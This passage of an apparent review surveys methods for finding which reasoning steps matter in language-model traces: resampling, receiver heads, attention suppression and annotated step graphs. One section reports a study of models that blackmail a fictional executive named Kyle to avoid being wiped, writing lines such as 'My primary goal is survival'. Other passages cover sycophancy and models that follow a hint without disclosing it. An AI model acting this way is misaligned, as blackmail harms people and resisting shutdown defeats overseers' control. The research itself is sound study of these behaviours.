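The filter leaves few rollouts for such sentences, and the researchers warn that the estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten. Small samples also inflate the estimate. If a sentence has no effect on a question with two possible answers, the estimated divergence still averages about ½(1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the numbers of rollouts without and with the sentence. With 100 rollouts that keep the sentence, this average is 0.015 if 50 rollouts replace it and nearly 0.07 if only eight do. This bias should raise the scores of computation sentences more, since they tend to have fewer usable replacements, but plans still scored higher.

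### Influence on a later sentence

The same rollouts can supply edges between steps. For a later sentence F from the original trace, Bogdan and colleagues calculate

influence(S → F) = P( F occurs | S kept ) − P( F occurs | S replaced by T, T ≉ S ).

F counts as occurring in a rollout if the closest sentence in the rollout has a similarity of at least 0.8 to F. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix omits the condition that T must differ from S, so the published values may be weaker than the formula implies.

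One of the incorrect traces concerns a book with pages numbered from 1 to 488, and the question is how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs. These are some of the influences in that trace:

| Earlier sentence | Later sentence | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to count the 4s in the units place | "Starting with the 4's." | +0.39 |
| The difference is 187 − 98 = 89 | "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." | +0.24 |
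| Plan to check the hundreds place for 4s again | Confirmation of that check | +0.43 |
| The three counts of 4s add up to 187 | Plan to check the hundreds place for 4s again | −0.22 |

The negative value means the sum made the later check less likely, a relation that a graph of premises can't represent. The check didn't help. The model had counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, and the correct difference is 90.

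Values like 0.4 are clearly larger than sampling noise, but the paper also interprets influences of 0.06 to 0.12. The difference between two shares, each from 100 rollouts, has a standard error of up to 0.07, and a trace of 144 sentences has more than 10,000 pairs of sentences, so many small edges will appear by chance. A sentence can also create edges by making the model write more, which gives every later sentence more opportunities to occur.

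A real influence may be indirect. If S makes a middle step 50 percentage points more likely, and that step makes F 60 points more likely, then S raises the chance of F by 0.5 · 0.6 = 30 points with no direct link between S and F. The formula is meant to measure the total effect, direct or indirect, so an edge doesn't show that the model used S when it wrote F.

### Content that comes back

A removed sentence can return later in the rollout. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, address this with a measure they call resilience, the number of times they have to intervene before the content stays away:

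1. Resample from the target sentence.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is most similar to the target.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold (again the median), add one to the score and resample from that sentence.
4. Stop when nothing in the new text is similar enough, or after a maximum number of rounds.

Suppose the model replaces s5 in the counting example with "So the answer is 70", but then checks its work and notices the double counting. The score is now 1. If we resample from the sentence where it notices the double counting, and the model finishes without mentioning it again, the process stops and the resilience of s5 is 1.

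Ordinary counterfactual importance treats the text with the late discovery as a rollout without s5, although it contains the same idea. Macar and colleagues therefore define counterfactual++ importance, which uses only rollouts where no sentence from that point on resembles S:

importance++ = D( p(A′ | no later sentence ≈ S) ‖ p(A) ).

In the first section's version of the example, 90% of the answers were 60 with s5 and 50% were 60 without it, which gives an importance of 0.51. If many of the 60s without s5 came from late discoveries, and only 5% of the answers are 60 after those are removed, importance++ is about 2.0.

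### What drives the decision to blackmail

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a scenario from Anthropic's research on agentic misalignment. In the scenario, the model handles a company's email under the name Alex and reads that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and will wipe it at 5 p.m. The researchers took 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 235B, and again generated 100 rollouts per sentence.

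Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their importance++ was negligible, at roughly 0.001 to 0.003, while sentences that formed a plan had higher values. Ordinary counterfactual importance was fairly even across sentence types. The researchers conclude that the statements about survival are more like rationalisations than causes of the blackmail.

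The high value for plans is partly built into the measure. Many of these sentences propose to threaten Kyle, and a model can hardly send him a threat without writing anything similar first, so requiring that no such sentence occurs nearly rules out blackmail. The same is true of s5, since a trace that never mentions the double counting will usually end in 70.

The low value for self-preservation has other possible explanations. The prompt tells the model to consider how its situation affects its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and the emails announce the wipe. Removing a sentence about survival leaves both in place, so a motive could still operate without it. The values are also smaller than the roughly 0.01 that sampling noise would produce with two evenly split outcomes and 100 rollouts on each side. Perhaps almost all the rollouts around these sentences ended the same way, in which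 case no sentence there could have looked important.

But a separate test supports the researchers' interpretation, because inserting statements about self-preservation into the traces hardly changed the rate of blackmail either. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and say it doesn't settle whether self-preservation plays a role inside the models.

### Why handwritten sentences can mislead

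Instead of resampling, a researcher could write a new sentence, insert it and observe the result. Macar and colleagues call such an edit off-policy if the model would be unlikely to write the sentence at that point. Off-policy edits include inserting sentences from other models or from the same model in a different context. To make an on-policy edit, they sample many continuations at that point and keep a sentence that expresses what they intended, such as doubt or an ethical concern.

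Off-policy sentences barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing, while on-policy sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar sentence triggers error correction, so the model ignores or overwrites it. If so, a handwritten edit can make a kind of thought look unimportant when the model has only rejected that wording.

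The model's next token depends only on the text before it, so the difference must come from the sentences themselves, not from any hidden state left over from sampling. But on-policy sentences may also be more specific. The on-policy sentence "However, that's speculative" refers to a particular idea about Kyle's passcode, while the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything.

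The researchers also classified what happened in the 128 characters after each insertion.

| Task | Handwritten: no effect | On-policy: no effect | Handwritten: plan changed | On-policy: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 24.5% | 11.4% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | 14.0% | 7.1% | 78.5% | 87.4% |
| MATH problems | 9.2% | 32.3% | 64.7% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the two kinds of edit changed the immediate plan almost equally often, so the large difference in outcomes must arise later in the trace. On MATH problems, the model ignored on-policy sentences more often than handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. The evidence against handwritten edits therefore comes mainly from the two decision-making scenarios.

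### Causes that hide each other

The final answer can also have two sufficient causes, like s7 and s9 in the counting example. Replacing s9 changes little because s7 is still in the text. If the model resamples from s7, it may reach 60 by the calculation in s9 instead. Both steps can then have an importance near zero, although the model would probably get the answer wrong with neither route. Importance++ doesn't solve this problem because it removes repetitions of the same content but keeps different calculations that reach the same result.

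Checks are especially likely to look useless by this measure because a check that confirms a correct result doesn't change the answer, even if the same habit would have caught an error in another trace. Bogdan and colleagues found lower counterfactual importance for self-checking sentences than for plans. They acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully address independent sufficient causes or formally examine error correction.

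Influence can also be spread too thinly for any one sentence to stand out. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions, they chose a trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They pasted longer and longer portions of it after the same question without the hint and sampled 100 continuations from each point. The share of hinted answers generally rose gradually, with no single turning point. Each sentence apparently biased the reasoning a little, so a graph that kept only strong edges would show hardly any of this. (By the researchers' own definition these transplants are off-policy, since the sentences come from a different context, but the model did not immediately correct them.)

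*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proposes AttriCoT, a method that avoids resampling. It measures how interventions on earlier steps affect the steps the model actually wrote, and it can combine several interventions in one causal model. In principle, removing two steps together could reveal causes that hide each other. The paper fairly criticises resampling for needing a lot of compute and being less local. It also claims that resampling gives no scores between individual steps, but the influence formula above does give them.

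### Fewer rollouts for each sentence

Macar and colleagues consider the amount of computation required to be the main limitation of resampling, and think the method is better suited to analyzing traces afterward than to monitoring a model as it runs. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to invite job candidates to an interview. The researchers spread the sampling over many traces, generating 500 for each version of each résumé and resampling only once from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters per résumé and averaged the change in the chance of a "yes" over each cluster.

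Resampling can separate a sentence's influence from its correlation with the outcome. Traces with the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in rejection 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the outcome. The sentence "But the question is whether to interview" raised the chance of an interview by 4.9 percentage points on one résumé and 6.2 on another, perhaps because it restated that the task was not to make the final hiring decision.

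Grouping sentences brings back the problem of deciding which ones are equivalent. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the chance of an interview by 2.7 points on one résumé, while "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by 1.0 to 1.3 points on four others. The paper still lists overqualification among the strongest reasons for a "no". A sentence's effect evidently depends on its context, and averaging over a cluster can hide that.

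### Other models and tasks

Bogdan and colleagues repeated their resampling on R1-Distill-Llama-8B with the same ten problems. Plans and expressions of uncertainty again had more counterfactual importance than computation and fact retrieval. But this model and the one they tested first were both trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so they may share patterns that other reasoning models lack.

*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń, 2026) uses a simpler version of the method to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In its conversations, a user talks about a personal worry and then suggests a wrong answer to a school science question. The four models have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and all but Falcon-H1R-7B are distilled versions of R1. The researchers generated 20 rollouts per sentence, compared accuracy before and after it, and did not filter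 out replacements with the same meaning. A sentence counts as an anchor if it changes accuracy by at least 50 percentage points.

For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 87% of the sycophantic traces contained an anchor, compared with 13% of the correct ones. Duszenko and colleagues infer that sycophancy depends on individual pivotal sentences, while correct reasoning is more evenly distributed. But they count 1,462 sentences that lowered accuracy by at least 50 points, about ten for each of the roughly 140 traces with an anchor. Accuracy has to recover before it can fall that far again, and they found only 360 sentences that raised it by as much. The count doesn't fit their definition unless accuracy repeatedly fell in one step and recovered over several.

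That study doesn't test whether plans matter more than calculations, because it sorts the anchors into other categories, such as false rationalisation. *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, the write-up of a five-day course project, comes closer by applying resampling to legal reasoning. It found that the most important sentences mainly retrieved facts rather than making plans. Such a short project is weak evidence, but the result is plausible because a legal judgment can depend on which fact the model brings up, whereas a mathematics problem usually states all the facts at the start.

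## Links read from attention

Resampling takes thousands of rollouts for each trace. Examining attention takes far less compute, because the model already calculates the attention weights when it processes a finished trace. Bogdan and colleagues score each sentence in their 20 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by the attention it receives from later text. They also block that attention and use the effect to draw edges from the sentence to later ones.

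### Receiver heads

The model has 48 layers with 40 attention heads each. For every head, Bogdan and colleagues average the attention weights between tokens into a matrix with a row for each attending sentence and a column for each sentence attended to. A sentence's score for that head is the mean of its column, counting only the rows for sentences at least four places later. A high score means that these later sentences, on average, attend strongly to it.

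Some heads spread this attention widely, while others concentrate it on a few sentences. The researchers measure the difference by kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest. For scores x with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ / σ⁴.

If a head gives five of ten sentences a score of 0.2 and the other five zero, the kurtosis is 1. If it gives one sentence 0.2 and the other nine zero, the kurtosis is 8.1. Multiplying all the scores by the same number doesn't change the kurtosis, so a head that sends very little of its attention that far back can still have a high kurtosis.

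Receiver heads are the heads with the highest average kurtosis. They are fairly stable, since a head's kurtosis on half of the problems correlates with its kurtosis on the other half at r = 0.67. The top 16 also tend to focus on the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads. But the average for randomly chosen heads is 0.45, so much of this overlap is not specific to receiver heads.

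Plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks receive the most attention through these heads, and computations receive little. Resampling, however, gave self-checks low counterfactual importance. Both results could be right, because later text may refer back to a check that did not change the answer.

R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed the same ordering. Bogdan and colleagues used the top 64 heads for that model because the differences were more pronounced than with 16, which makes the replication a little less independent. They found receiver heads concentrated in the later layers of the Qwen model but not of the Llama model. *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, the short project on legal reasoning, found receiver heads in the same Llama model mainly in layers 19 to 31 of 32. Their location may depend on the task or on the number of heads counted.

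### Comparing and removing the heads

To see whether reasoning training sharpens attention, Bogdan and colleagues gave the same traces to the base model Qwen-14B. The most attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention through the reasoning model's top 16 heads as through the base model's. Position in the trace can't explain this, because both models read the same sentences in the same order. However, the researchers call the conclusion that reasoning training sharpens attention "somewhat tenuous". The base model was reading text that another model had written, and they found no such difference for Llama-8B.

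They also switched heads off and had the model attempt 32 MATH problems 16 times each. As a control, they switched off other heads from the same layers. With all heads on, accuracy was 64.1%.

| Heads switched off | Receiver heads | Control heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Switching off 128 heads made no significant difference in either group. The gap at 512 is significant (p = 0.02), but 512 is more than a quarter of the model's 1,920 heads, whereas the sentence scores come from 16 to 64. The experiment suggests that heads with concentrated attention matter more than others on average, but it doesn't show that the 16 most concentrated ones matter. The researchers suggest that a long trace gives the model many chances to correct errors, which could explain why it tolerates losing so many heads.

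### Weight, influence and position

A large attention weight doesn't guarantee influence, because later layers may not use what the head passes on, and other heads may supply the same information.

A reasoning step can also shape the answer indirectly, through the marker that ends the thinking, even if it receives little attention from the answer itself. *CRISP* (2026) found that models writing a final answer attend mainly to this marker and less to the reasoning. Removing the steps that received the most attention from the marker sharply raised the answer's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model, whereas removing the least attended steps raised it only slightly.

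Attention also leaves out how uncertain the model still was. *Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. Across decoding states, attention correlated with the measured effects of interventions at 0.28 to 0.55, and weighting attention by the model's uncertainty raised the correlation to 0.78 to 0.84.

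In the reasoning traces, receiver-head scores correlate only weakly with resampling. For each sentence, Bogdan and colleagues used resampling to measure its influence on distant later sentences, then averaged the absolute values. The average rank correlation with attention was 0.22, and it was positive in 18 of the 20 traces. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in rank. The legal project, using a 1.5B Qwen model on a few cases, found a similar correlation of 0.23 between attention and a sentence's effect on the verdict. Most of that model's attention went to recent sentences, and most of the influential sentences received less attention than average.

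A sentence's position distorts its score in two opposite ways. Each token's attention weights add up to one, so later sentences divide their attention among more candidates. If a head spread its attention evenly over all earlier sentences of a 100-sentence trace, sentence 10 would score 2.3 times as high as sentence 90. Real heads, however, attend more to nearby text, which raises the scores of sentences near the end because all the text after them is nearby.

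Bogdan and colleagues see no reason why these effects should cancel out. They leave out the nearest sentences but make no other correction. They say they found no sign in exploratory checks that position invalidates their findings, but they report no figures.

### Blocking attention to one sentence

To get closer to causes, the researchers prevent all later tokens from attending to sentence i, in every head and layer, and let the model process the rest of the original text. For each token t of a later sentence j, they calculate the KL divergence Dₜ between the model's predictions with and without access to i. The edge from i to j has the strength

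effect(i → j) = average of log Dₜ over the tokens t in j.

Because the text stays fixed, no rollouts are necessary. A trace of 144 sentences needs only about 145 passes through the model.

Averaging logarithms gives little weight to a single large change. If hiding a sentence produces divergences of 0.001, 0.001 and 1 on three tokens, the average is the same as for three divergences of 0.01. A sentence in which all three tokens change by 0.02 would score higher, even though the sentence with the single large change may contain the number that decides the answer.

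Bogdan and colleagues intend this method to isolate direct effects, whereas resampling measures the total effect. But the block also applies to the tokens between the two sentences, so the model's internal representation of those tokens changes even though their wording doesn't, and that change can affect sentence j. The measured effect is direct only in that it doesn't pass through changes in the intermediate text.

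A more basic difficulty is that the model was not trained with such gaps. In training, it could always attend to everything before the current token. Later text may also still refer to the hidden sentence. If the predictions change, the cause may be the loss of information the model was using or the gap itself. The legal project instead deleted sentences, which avoids a gap in the positions but still leaves references to missing text.

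Rollouts don't have this problem because the model writes them itself, so Bogdan and colleagues check the suppression results against resampling. The matrices from the two methods correlate at 0.20 on average, and positively in 19 of the 20 traces. For sentences fewer than five apart, the average correlation is 0.34. The researchers consider these values substantial, given that the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy.

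Distance could account for some of the agreement. In the legal project, sentences depended most on the sentence immediately before them, and Lee and colleagues found that distance was the main reason suppression scores correlated with their text-based edges. Distance could have this effect even within a range of four sentences. Comparing only pairs at equal distances would remove it.

### How many bits 66666 needs

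Bogdan and colleagues demonstrate all three methods on one trace, about how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has when written in base 2. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, which would give 5 × 4 = 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count.

These are the main steps, numbered from 0 as in the paper:

| Sentence | What the model writes |
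|---|---|
| 8 | Five digits of four bits each make 20 bits |
| 12 | It should convert the number or check for a leading zero |
| 13 | Alternatively, it could find the decimal value and count the bits from that |
| 32 | The decimal value comes to 419,430 |
| 41 | The number of bits is 19 |
| 43–44 | This method gives 19, so there is a discrepancy |
| 46 | It decides to check its calculations |
| 59 | The decimal value seems correct |
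| 65 | It asks why there is a difference |
| 66 | Perhaps leading zeros don't count |

The conversion adds 6 × 65,536, 6 × 4,096, 6 × 256, 6 × 16 and 6 to get 419,430. The model uses the rule that a number N needs floor(log₂ N) + 1 bits, where "floor" means rounding down. Since 419,430 lies between 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and 2¹⁹ = 524,288, the logarithm rounds down to 18 and the result is 19. The model then refers back to its earlier answer of 20, repeats both calculations, gets 19 again and checks the first method for the mistake.

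Resampling places the turn at sentence 13, which has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Expected accuracy falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at 13. Of the five alternatives to sentence 13 that the paper lists, the two that led to the right answer proposed converting the number to decimal or converting it step by step. Another began by writing the first digit as 0110 but led to a wrong answer, so writing out the leading zero was not enough.

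Receiver heads help divide the trace into parts. In their summary, *Thought anchors: which LLM reasoning steps matter*, Bogdan and colleagues list sentences 20, 34, 42, 46, 59 and 64 among those that receive high attention. In order, these sentences begin the decimal calculation, introduce the formula for bits, recall the earlier 20, start the check, accept its result and return to the conflict. The heads show only which sentences receive high attention; the researchers chose where each part begins and ends and named its purpose.

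Attention suppression supplies links between particular sentences. The researchers picked out five local maxima in the matrix, meaning values higher than those around them:

```
12 (recheck) ──┬──> 43 (19 bits) ──> 65 (why the difference?)
               │
               └──> 66 (leading zeros)

32 (419,430) ──┬──> 46 (check the calculations)
               │
               └──> 59 (value seems correct)
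```

They read the upper group as a pattern of self-correction, in which a doubtful answer leads to a conflict, which leads to an explanation. They call this pattern a tentative "CoT circuit" (CoT is short for chain of thought). The lower group is the check of the decimal value.

### How much of the story the measurements support

The evidence is strongest for the importance of sentence 13, because the model's answers changed when it wrote something else there. The self-correction pattern depends more on interpretation. The 74 sentences in the published transcript form 2,701 pairs, and the researchers discuss five that make sense together. They don't report how often resampling sentence 43 stops the model from writing the question in sentence 65, which would directly test the link between the two sentences.

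The links also have gaps. Sentences 8 and 11 state the wrong answer and sentence 42 recalls it, so a reader would probably trace the conflict back to them, but none of the five links makes that connection. There is also no link from the question in sentence 65 to the explanation in sentence 66.

Another possible explanation for the link from sentence 12 to sentence 66 is shared wording, since both mention leading zeros. In the legal project, a sentence strongly affected one 16 sentences later, but both contained "The prosecution says" and "the threshold". The project's suspected explanation for that link is induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text by copying what followed it before. Sentence 12 may have given the model the idea it used in 66, or it may only have made the words of 66 easier to predict.

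Bogdan and colleagues say that many sentences found by suppression also receive high attention from receiver heads. Of the six examples in their summary, only sentences 46 and 59 appear in the five links. Sentences 42 and 64 are next to linked ones, so the two methods seem to agree better on passages than on exact sentences.

The diagram makes the end of the trace look tidier than it is. Sentence 66 suggests that leading zeros don't count, but sentence 68 returns to 20 bits, and sentence 71 raises the question of which answer is correct. Sentence 72 then repeats the explanation.

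### Planning tokens and anchor tokens

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *ARBOR*, looked for a similar structure among single tokens in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K problems and ranked its attention heads by how far back each one attends on average, calling the lowest 30% local heads and the highest 30% global heads.

The local heads are used to calculate how far back each token attends, with any distance above 10 tokens counted as 10. This value rises where a new phrase begins and falls within a familiar one, such as at "way" in "by the way". The global heads are used to calculate future attention influence (FAI), the average attention a token receives from tokens 10 to 100 places later.

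In the pattern they call "preplan-and-anchor", the model attends further back when writing an introductory token, then writes an anchor token that later tokens keep attending to. On 70 problems, 52.5% of FAI peaks came at or just after a peak in how far back the model attended, compared with 36.9% when the peaks were shuffled. Nearly half the anchors therefore don't follow the pattern. Peaks from receiver heads and global heads coincided 60.8% of the time, compared with 22.4% by chance, so the two ways of selecting heads identify many of the same tokens.

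Using a fixed range of distances removes part of the position problem, except near the end of a trace, where the average covers only the closest later tokens, which usually attend more strongly. Li and colleagues observe that high-FAI tokens become denser towards the final answer and attribute this to the model consolidating its reasoning, but the shorter range may contribute.

They also replaced tokens with other likely candidates and let the model continue. The new and old continuations shared 53.4% of their content words when the replaced token had high FAI and 63.1% when it had low FAI. This is better evidence than attention alone, but if low-FAI tokens are mostly the predictable parts of phrases, the model may have had fewer real alternatives there.

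They mainly used the scores for training. Reinforcement learning usually gives every token of an answer the same credit, but they multiplied the credit of selected tokens by 1.5. On the Countdown number puzzle, accuracy was 52.6% with equal credit, 55.0% with extra credit for random tokens, and 63.1% with extra credit for anchors and the tokens that introduce them. Average gains in mathematics were two to four points. The scores evidently identify tokens worth rewarding, but better training results don't show which steps depend on which.

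### Scoring steps and removing them

*Attention as a Compass* (2025) builds a matrix of attention between whole steps for each head, sums the attention each step receives from all later steps, and keeps each step's highest sum across the heads. A sum favours early steps more than an average does because more steps come after them.

Other methods keep only the links from steps to the final answer. *ATTNPO* (2026) looks for heads that attend from the answer to essential steps but not to redundant ones. *ThoughtFold* (2026) averages the attention over a step's tokens in one middle layer and treats low-scoring steps as candidates for removal. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) sums the attention instead, so a long step can score highly by having more tokens. It also notes that scores for a single trace vary with the trace's length and structure, and it uses the scores to train a representation of the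 steps instead of applying them directly to each new trace.

Two methods use suppression. *KisMATH* (2025) blocks attention to the tokens along a reasoning path and finds that the model becomes significantly less certain of the answer. *OBC-Prune* (2026) measures each sentence's average effect on all later tokens, then subtracts a correction for the advantage earlier sentences have. Unlike Bogdan and colleagues, it averages the KL divergences themselves, so one strongly affected token can raise a sentence's score considerably.

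Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) apply receiver heads to distillation in *Hiding in Plain Sight*. In distillation, a smaller student model learns from a teacher's traces. They delete highly attended sentences from published traces to make the traces less useful for copying the teacher. To test whether a student picks up the teacher's anchors, they scored the same 128 traces with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, using each model's own receiver heads.

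| | MATH: rank correlation | MATH: overlap of top five | MMLU: rank correlation | MMLU: overlap of top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| After distillation | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.31 |

Overlap here means the number of sentences in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The student and teacher already agreed closely before the student had learned anything from the teacher, so most of their agreement must come from something else, probably the text itself, including the wording and position of its sentences. This is evidence against Hartman and colleagues' conclusion that the student inherits the teacher's anchors.

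Students trained on the edited traces learned less. However, the method deletes sentences by category before it considers attention, starting with those that express uncertainty, make plans or check earlier work. Removing these kinds of sentence may explain the loss, whether or not the receiver heads had found the most influential sentences.

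## How the choice of nodes, edges and annotator changes the findings

Two studies that disagree about how models reason usually differ in several choices at once: how to cut the trace, which steps to merge, what an edge means and who draws it. A few studies changed one of these choices and kept the rest fixed, which gives some idea of how much a finding depends on that choice.

Two of these tests come from work with other aims. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) merges five traces of one problem into a single graph and uses it to write a better solution, a method called CRAFT. (This is not the team behind *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.) *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026) draws graphs of the diagnostic explanations that five closed models wrote, to see whether a model reasons the same way about similar patients. The table compares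 both methods with the earlier ones.

| Method | Step | Merging | Meaning of an edge | Cycles | What draws the edges | Check on the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Step of a written solution | None | The later step needs the earlier one as a premise | No | Language model | People checked 71 reference samples |
| *DAG-MATH* | Single conclusion | None | The later step cites the earlier one | No | The solving model | Code check of 50 reference graphs |
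| Liu and colleagues | Numbered step with a subgoal | None | The earlier step is in a minimal supporting set | No, by assumption | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Two other annotator models |
| Berdoz and colleagues | Single claim | Some repeated claims | A puzzle rule or a restatement | No | GPT-5-mini | People checked 200 rule applications |
| Feng and colleagues | Step, as Claude divides the text | Left to Claude | The later step uses information from the earlier one | Not if edges run forward | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No agreement figure for failed steps |
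| Jiang and colleagues | Text between phrases such as "Wait" | None | The trace moves to another stage of the solution | No (tree) | DeepSeek-V3 and a program | Prediction of correct answers |
| *Mapping the Minds of LLMs* | Group of neighbouring paragraphs | None | Support or contradiction | No | DeepSeek-V3 | Repeated readings |
| Banfi and colleagues | Text between words such as "therefore" | Steps labelled as repetitions | One of five relations | Yes | Llama-3.1-8B | Two people and Claude labelled 95 pairs |
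| Lee and colleagues | Sentence or clause | None | One of 14 relations | No | Gemini models | 31 hand-labelled traces |
| Minegishi and colleagues | Line | Lines with similar activations | One line follows another | Yes | Order of the text | Other layers and numbers of clusters |
| Chen and colleagues | 256 tokens | None, but connected slices form a state | Two slices share active neurons | Yes, without direction | Program | Two blinded human studies |
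| Bogdan and colleagues, resampling | Sentence | None | Keeping the earlier sentence changes how often the later one occurs | No | The model's rollouts | Second model |
| Bogdan and colleagues, attention suppression | Sentence | None | Hiding the earlier sentence changes predictions of the later one | No | The model's predictions | Correlation with resampling |
| Ling and colleagues (CRAFT) | Step of a trace | Identical steps in five traces | Logical relation | Yes, until a program removes them | The solving model | Known proofs of 500 problems |
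| Patel | Finding, diagnosis or other clinical item | Repeated labels | Evidence for or against a diagnosis, or a change of mind | No | GPT-5.4 | One physician checked 30 graphs |

Only three of these methods can produce a directed cycle, and all three merge steps. But merging steps doesn't always allow cycles. Berdoz and colleagues keep only the first derivation of a repeated claim, and in Patel's graphs no edge leaves a diagnosis, so neither method can produce one.

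The last column lists different kinds of checks. People who label edges can find wrong ones, but a graph that predicts correct answers may only be reflecting trace length or question difficulty.

### Where one step ends

Banfi and colleagues first tried to divide traces into steps by meaning. They turned sentences into embeddings (lists of numbers meant to represent meaning) and tested several ways of finding boundaries, including K-means clustering, a second method that rewards similar sentences within a step and penalises complexity, and a third that scores boundaries at several scales. None produced boundaries stable enough to analyse. The embeddings often reflected sentence length and recurring phrases more than the reasoning. The researchers give no figures for these pilot runs.

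Bogdan and colleagues also use embeddings to decide whether a resampled sentence differs in meaning from the original. If their embeddings also respond to length and stock phrases, their cut-off will misclassify some replacements.

Banfi and colleagues instead split traces into steps at marker words. In 545 traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 91.5% of these steps agreed with GPT-5 Mini's division of the text, and nearly all the rest (8.4%) combined text that GPT-5 Mini had separated. The errors were unevenly spread, and in about 13% of the traces more than a tenth of the steps were wrong. GPT-5 Mini had also helped to choose the marker words, so the comparison was not independent. Each model needs its own word list, and the researchers did not try the method on programming tasks.

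The errors can bias a result because nearly all of them go in one direction. If one step contains both a necessary calculation and a remark that nothing uses, the whole step counts as used. If it contains both a plan and the calculation that carries it out, the graph can't show which of them mattered. Banfi and colleagues used the marker words for all their reported results, so it is unclear whether their findings about early planning and wasted steps would hold if the steps were divided more finely.

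### Similar scores, different conclusions

Liu and colleagues tested the choice of annotator more thoroughly. They measured how much the model's predictions depend on earlier text by comparing its predictions given all the earlier steps, only the minimal set of supporting steps, or none. Unfaithfulness is the share of this dependence that goes beyond the supporting steps, and inefficiency is the share that belongs to off-path steps.

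DeepSeek V4 Pro drew the original graphs. For Qwen3-30B's responses to MATH problems, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash drew them again from the same prompt. Edge F1 between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.92 to 0.95, and the average scores were close:

| Annotator | Unfaithfulness of the answer | Unfaithfulness of the whole response | Inefficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.8% | 19.2% | 8.4% |
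| GPT-6.1 Terra | 2.7% | 19.8% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.7% | 20.9% | 8.5% |

The responses were easy to annotate because the prompt asked for three to ten numbered steps, each with a subgoal, reasoning and a result. Lee and colleagues used longer, less orderly traces and 14 edge labels, and their annotator's edge F1 against human annotations was only 0.646. Agreement between models also can't reveal mistakes they all make.

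The researchers then repeated their main experiments on MATH with Terra's graphs. In one experiment, they gave the model the answer from its earlier response, said that an expert endorsed it, and told the model not to mention this. In another, they secretly gave it subgoals from that response. In two other prompts, they told it to avoid redundant reasoning or to elaborate on off-path steps. In a separate test, they kept DeepSeek as annotator but let Qwen3 write without the step template, then had DeepSeek divide the text.

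| Change from the ordinary prompt | DeepSeek, template | Terra, template | DeepSeek, no template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed answer: unfaithfulness of the answer | 3.1% to 5.0% | 2.8% to 4.8% | 9.2% to 18.5% |
| Secret subgoals: unfaithfulness of the response | 17.7% to 18.9% | 19.7% to 19.8% | Not tested |
| Avoid redundancy: inefficiency | 35.6% to 17.7% | 24.7% to 17.7% | 17.4% to 11.4% |
| Elaborate on off-path steps: inefficiency | 35.6% to 48.5% | 24.7% to 49.7% | 17.4% to 53.1% |

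The effects of an endorsed answer and of the two prompts about redundancy appear every time. The effect of the secret subgoals nearly disappears with Terra's graphs, falling from 1.3 percentage points to 0.2. Even the original effect is smaller than the 1.7-point gap between DeepSeek and Gemini on identical responses. Liu and colleagues describe the repeated results as consistent with their main conclusions, but the subgoal effect on MATH depends on the annotator. The effect was much larger (6.9 points) on a set of questions that combine facts from several documents, but the researchers did not repeat that test with Terra.

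The inefficiency of ordinary responses is 8.4% in one table and 35.6% in the other, even though both use the same model, annotator and source of problems. The difference must come from which questions each average includes. The comparison of prompts covers only questions that the researchers could score under all three prompts, and a model can elaborate on off-path steps only if its original response had some. This requirement probably excluded most of the efficient responses. Terra would have found off-path steps in a somewhat different set of responses, which may be why its starting value is 24.7%.

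Dropping the template changes the text as well as its division into steps, so the last column doesn't isolate the effect of segmentation. Liu and colleagues also report no clear link between inefficiency and wrong answers, but the test without the template weakens that finding. They measure such links with Cliff's delta, the chance that a wrong response scores higher than a correct one minus the chance that it scores lower. For inefficiency, delta was 0.08 with Terra's graphs of templated responses but 0.31 without the template.

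### Clean proofs as an easy test

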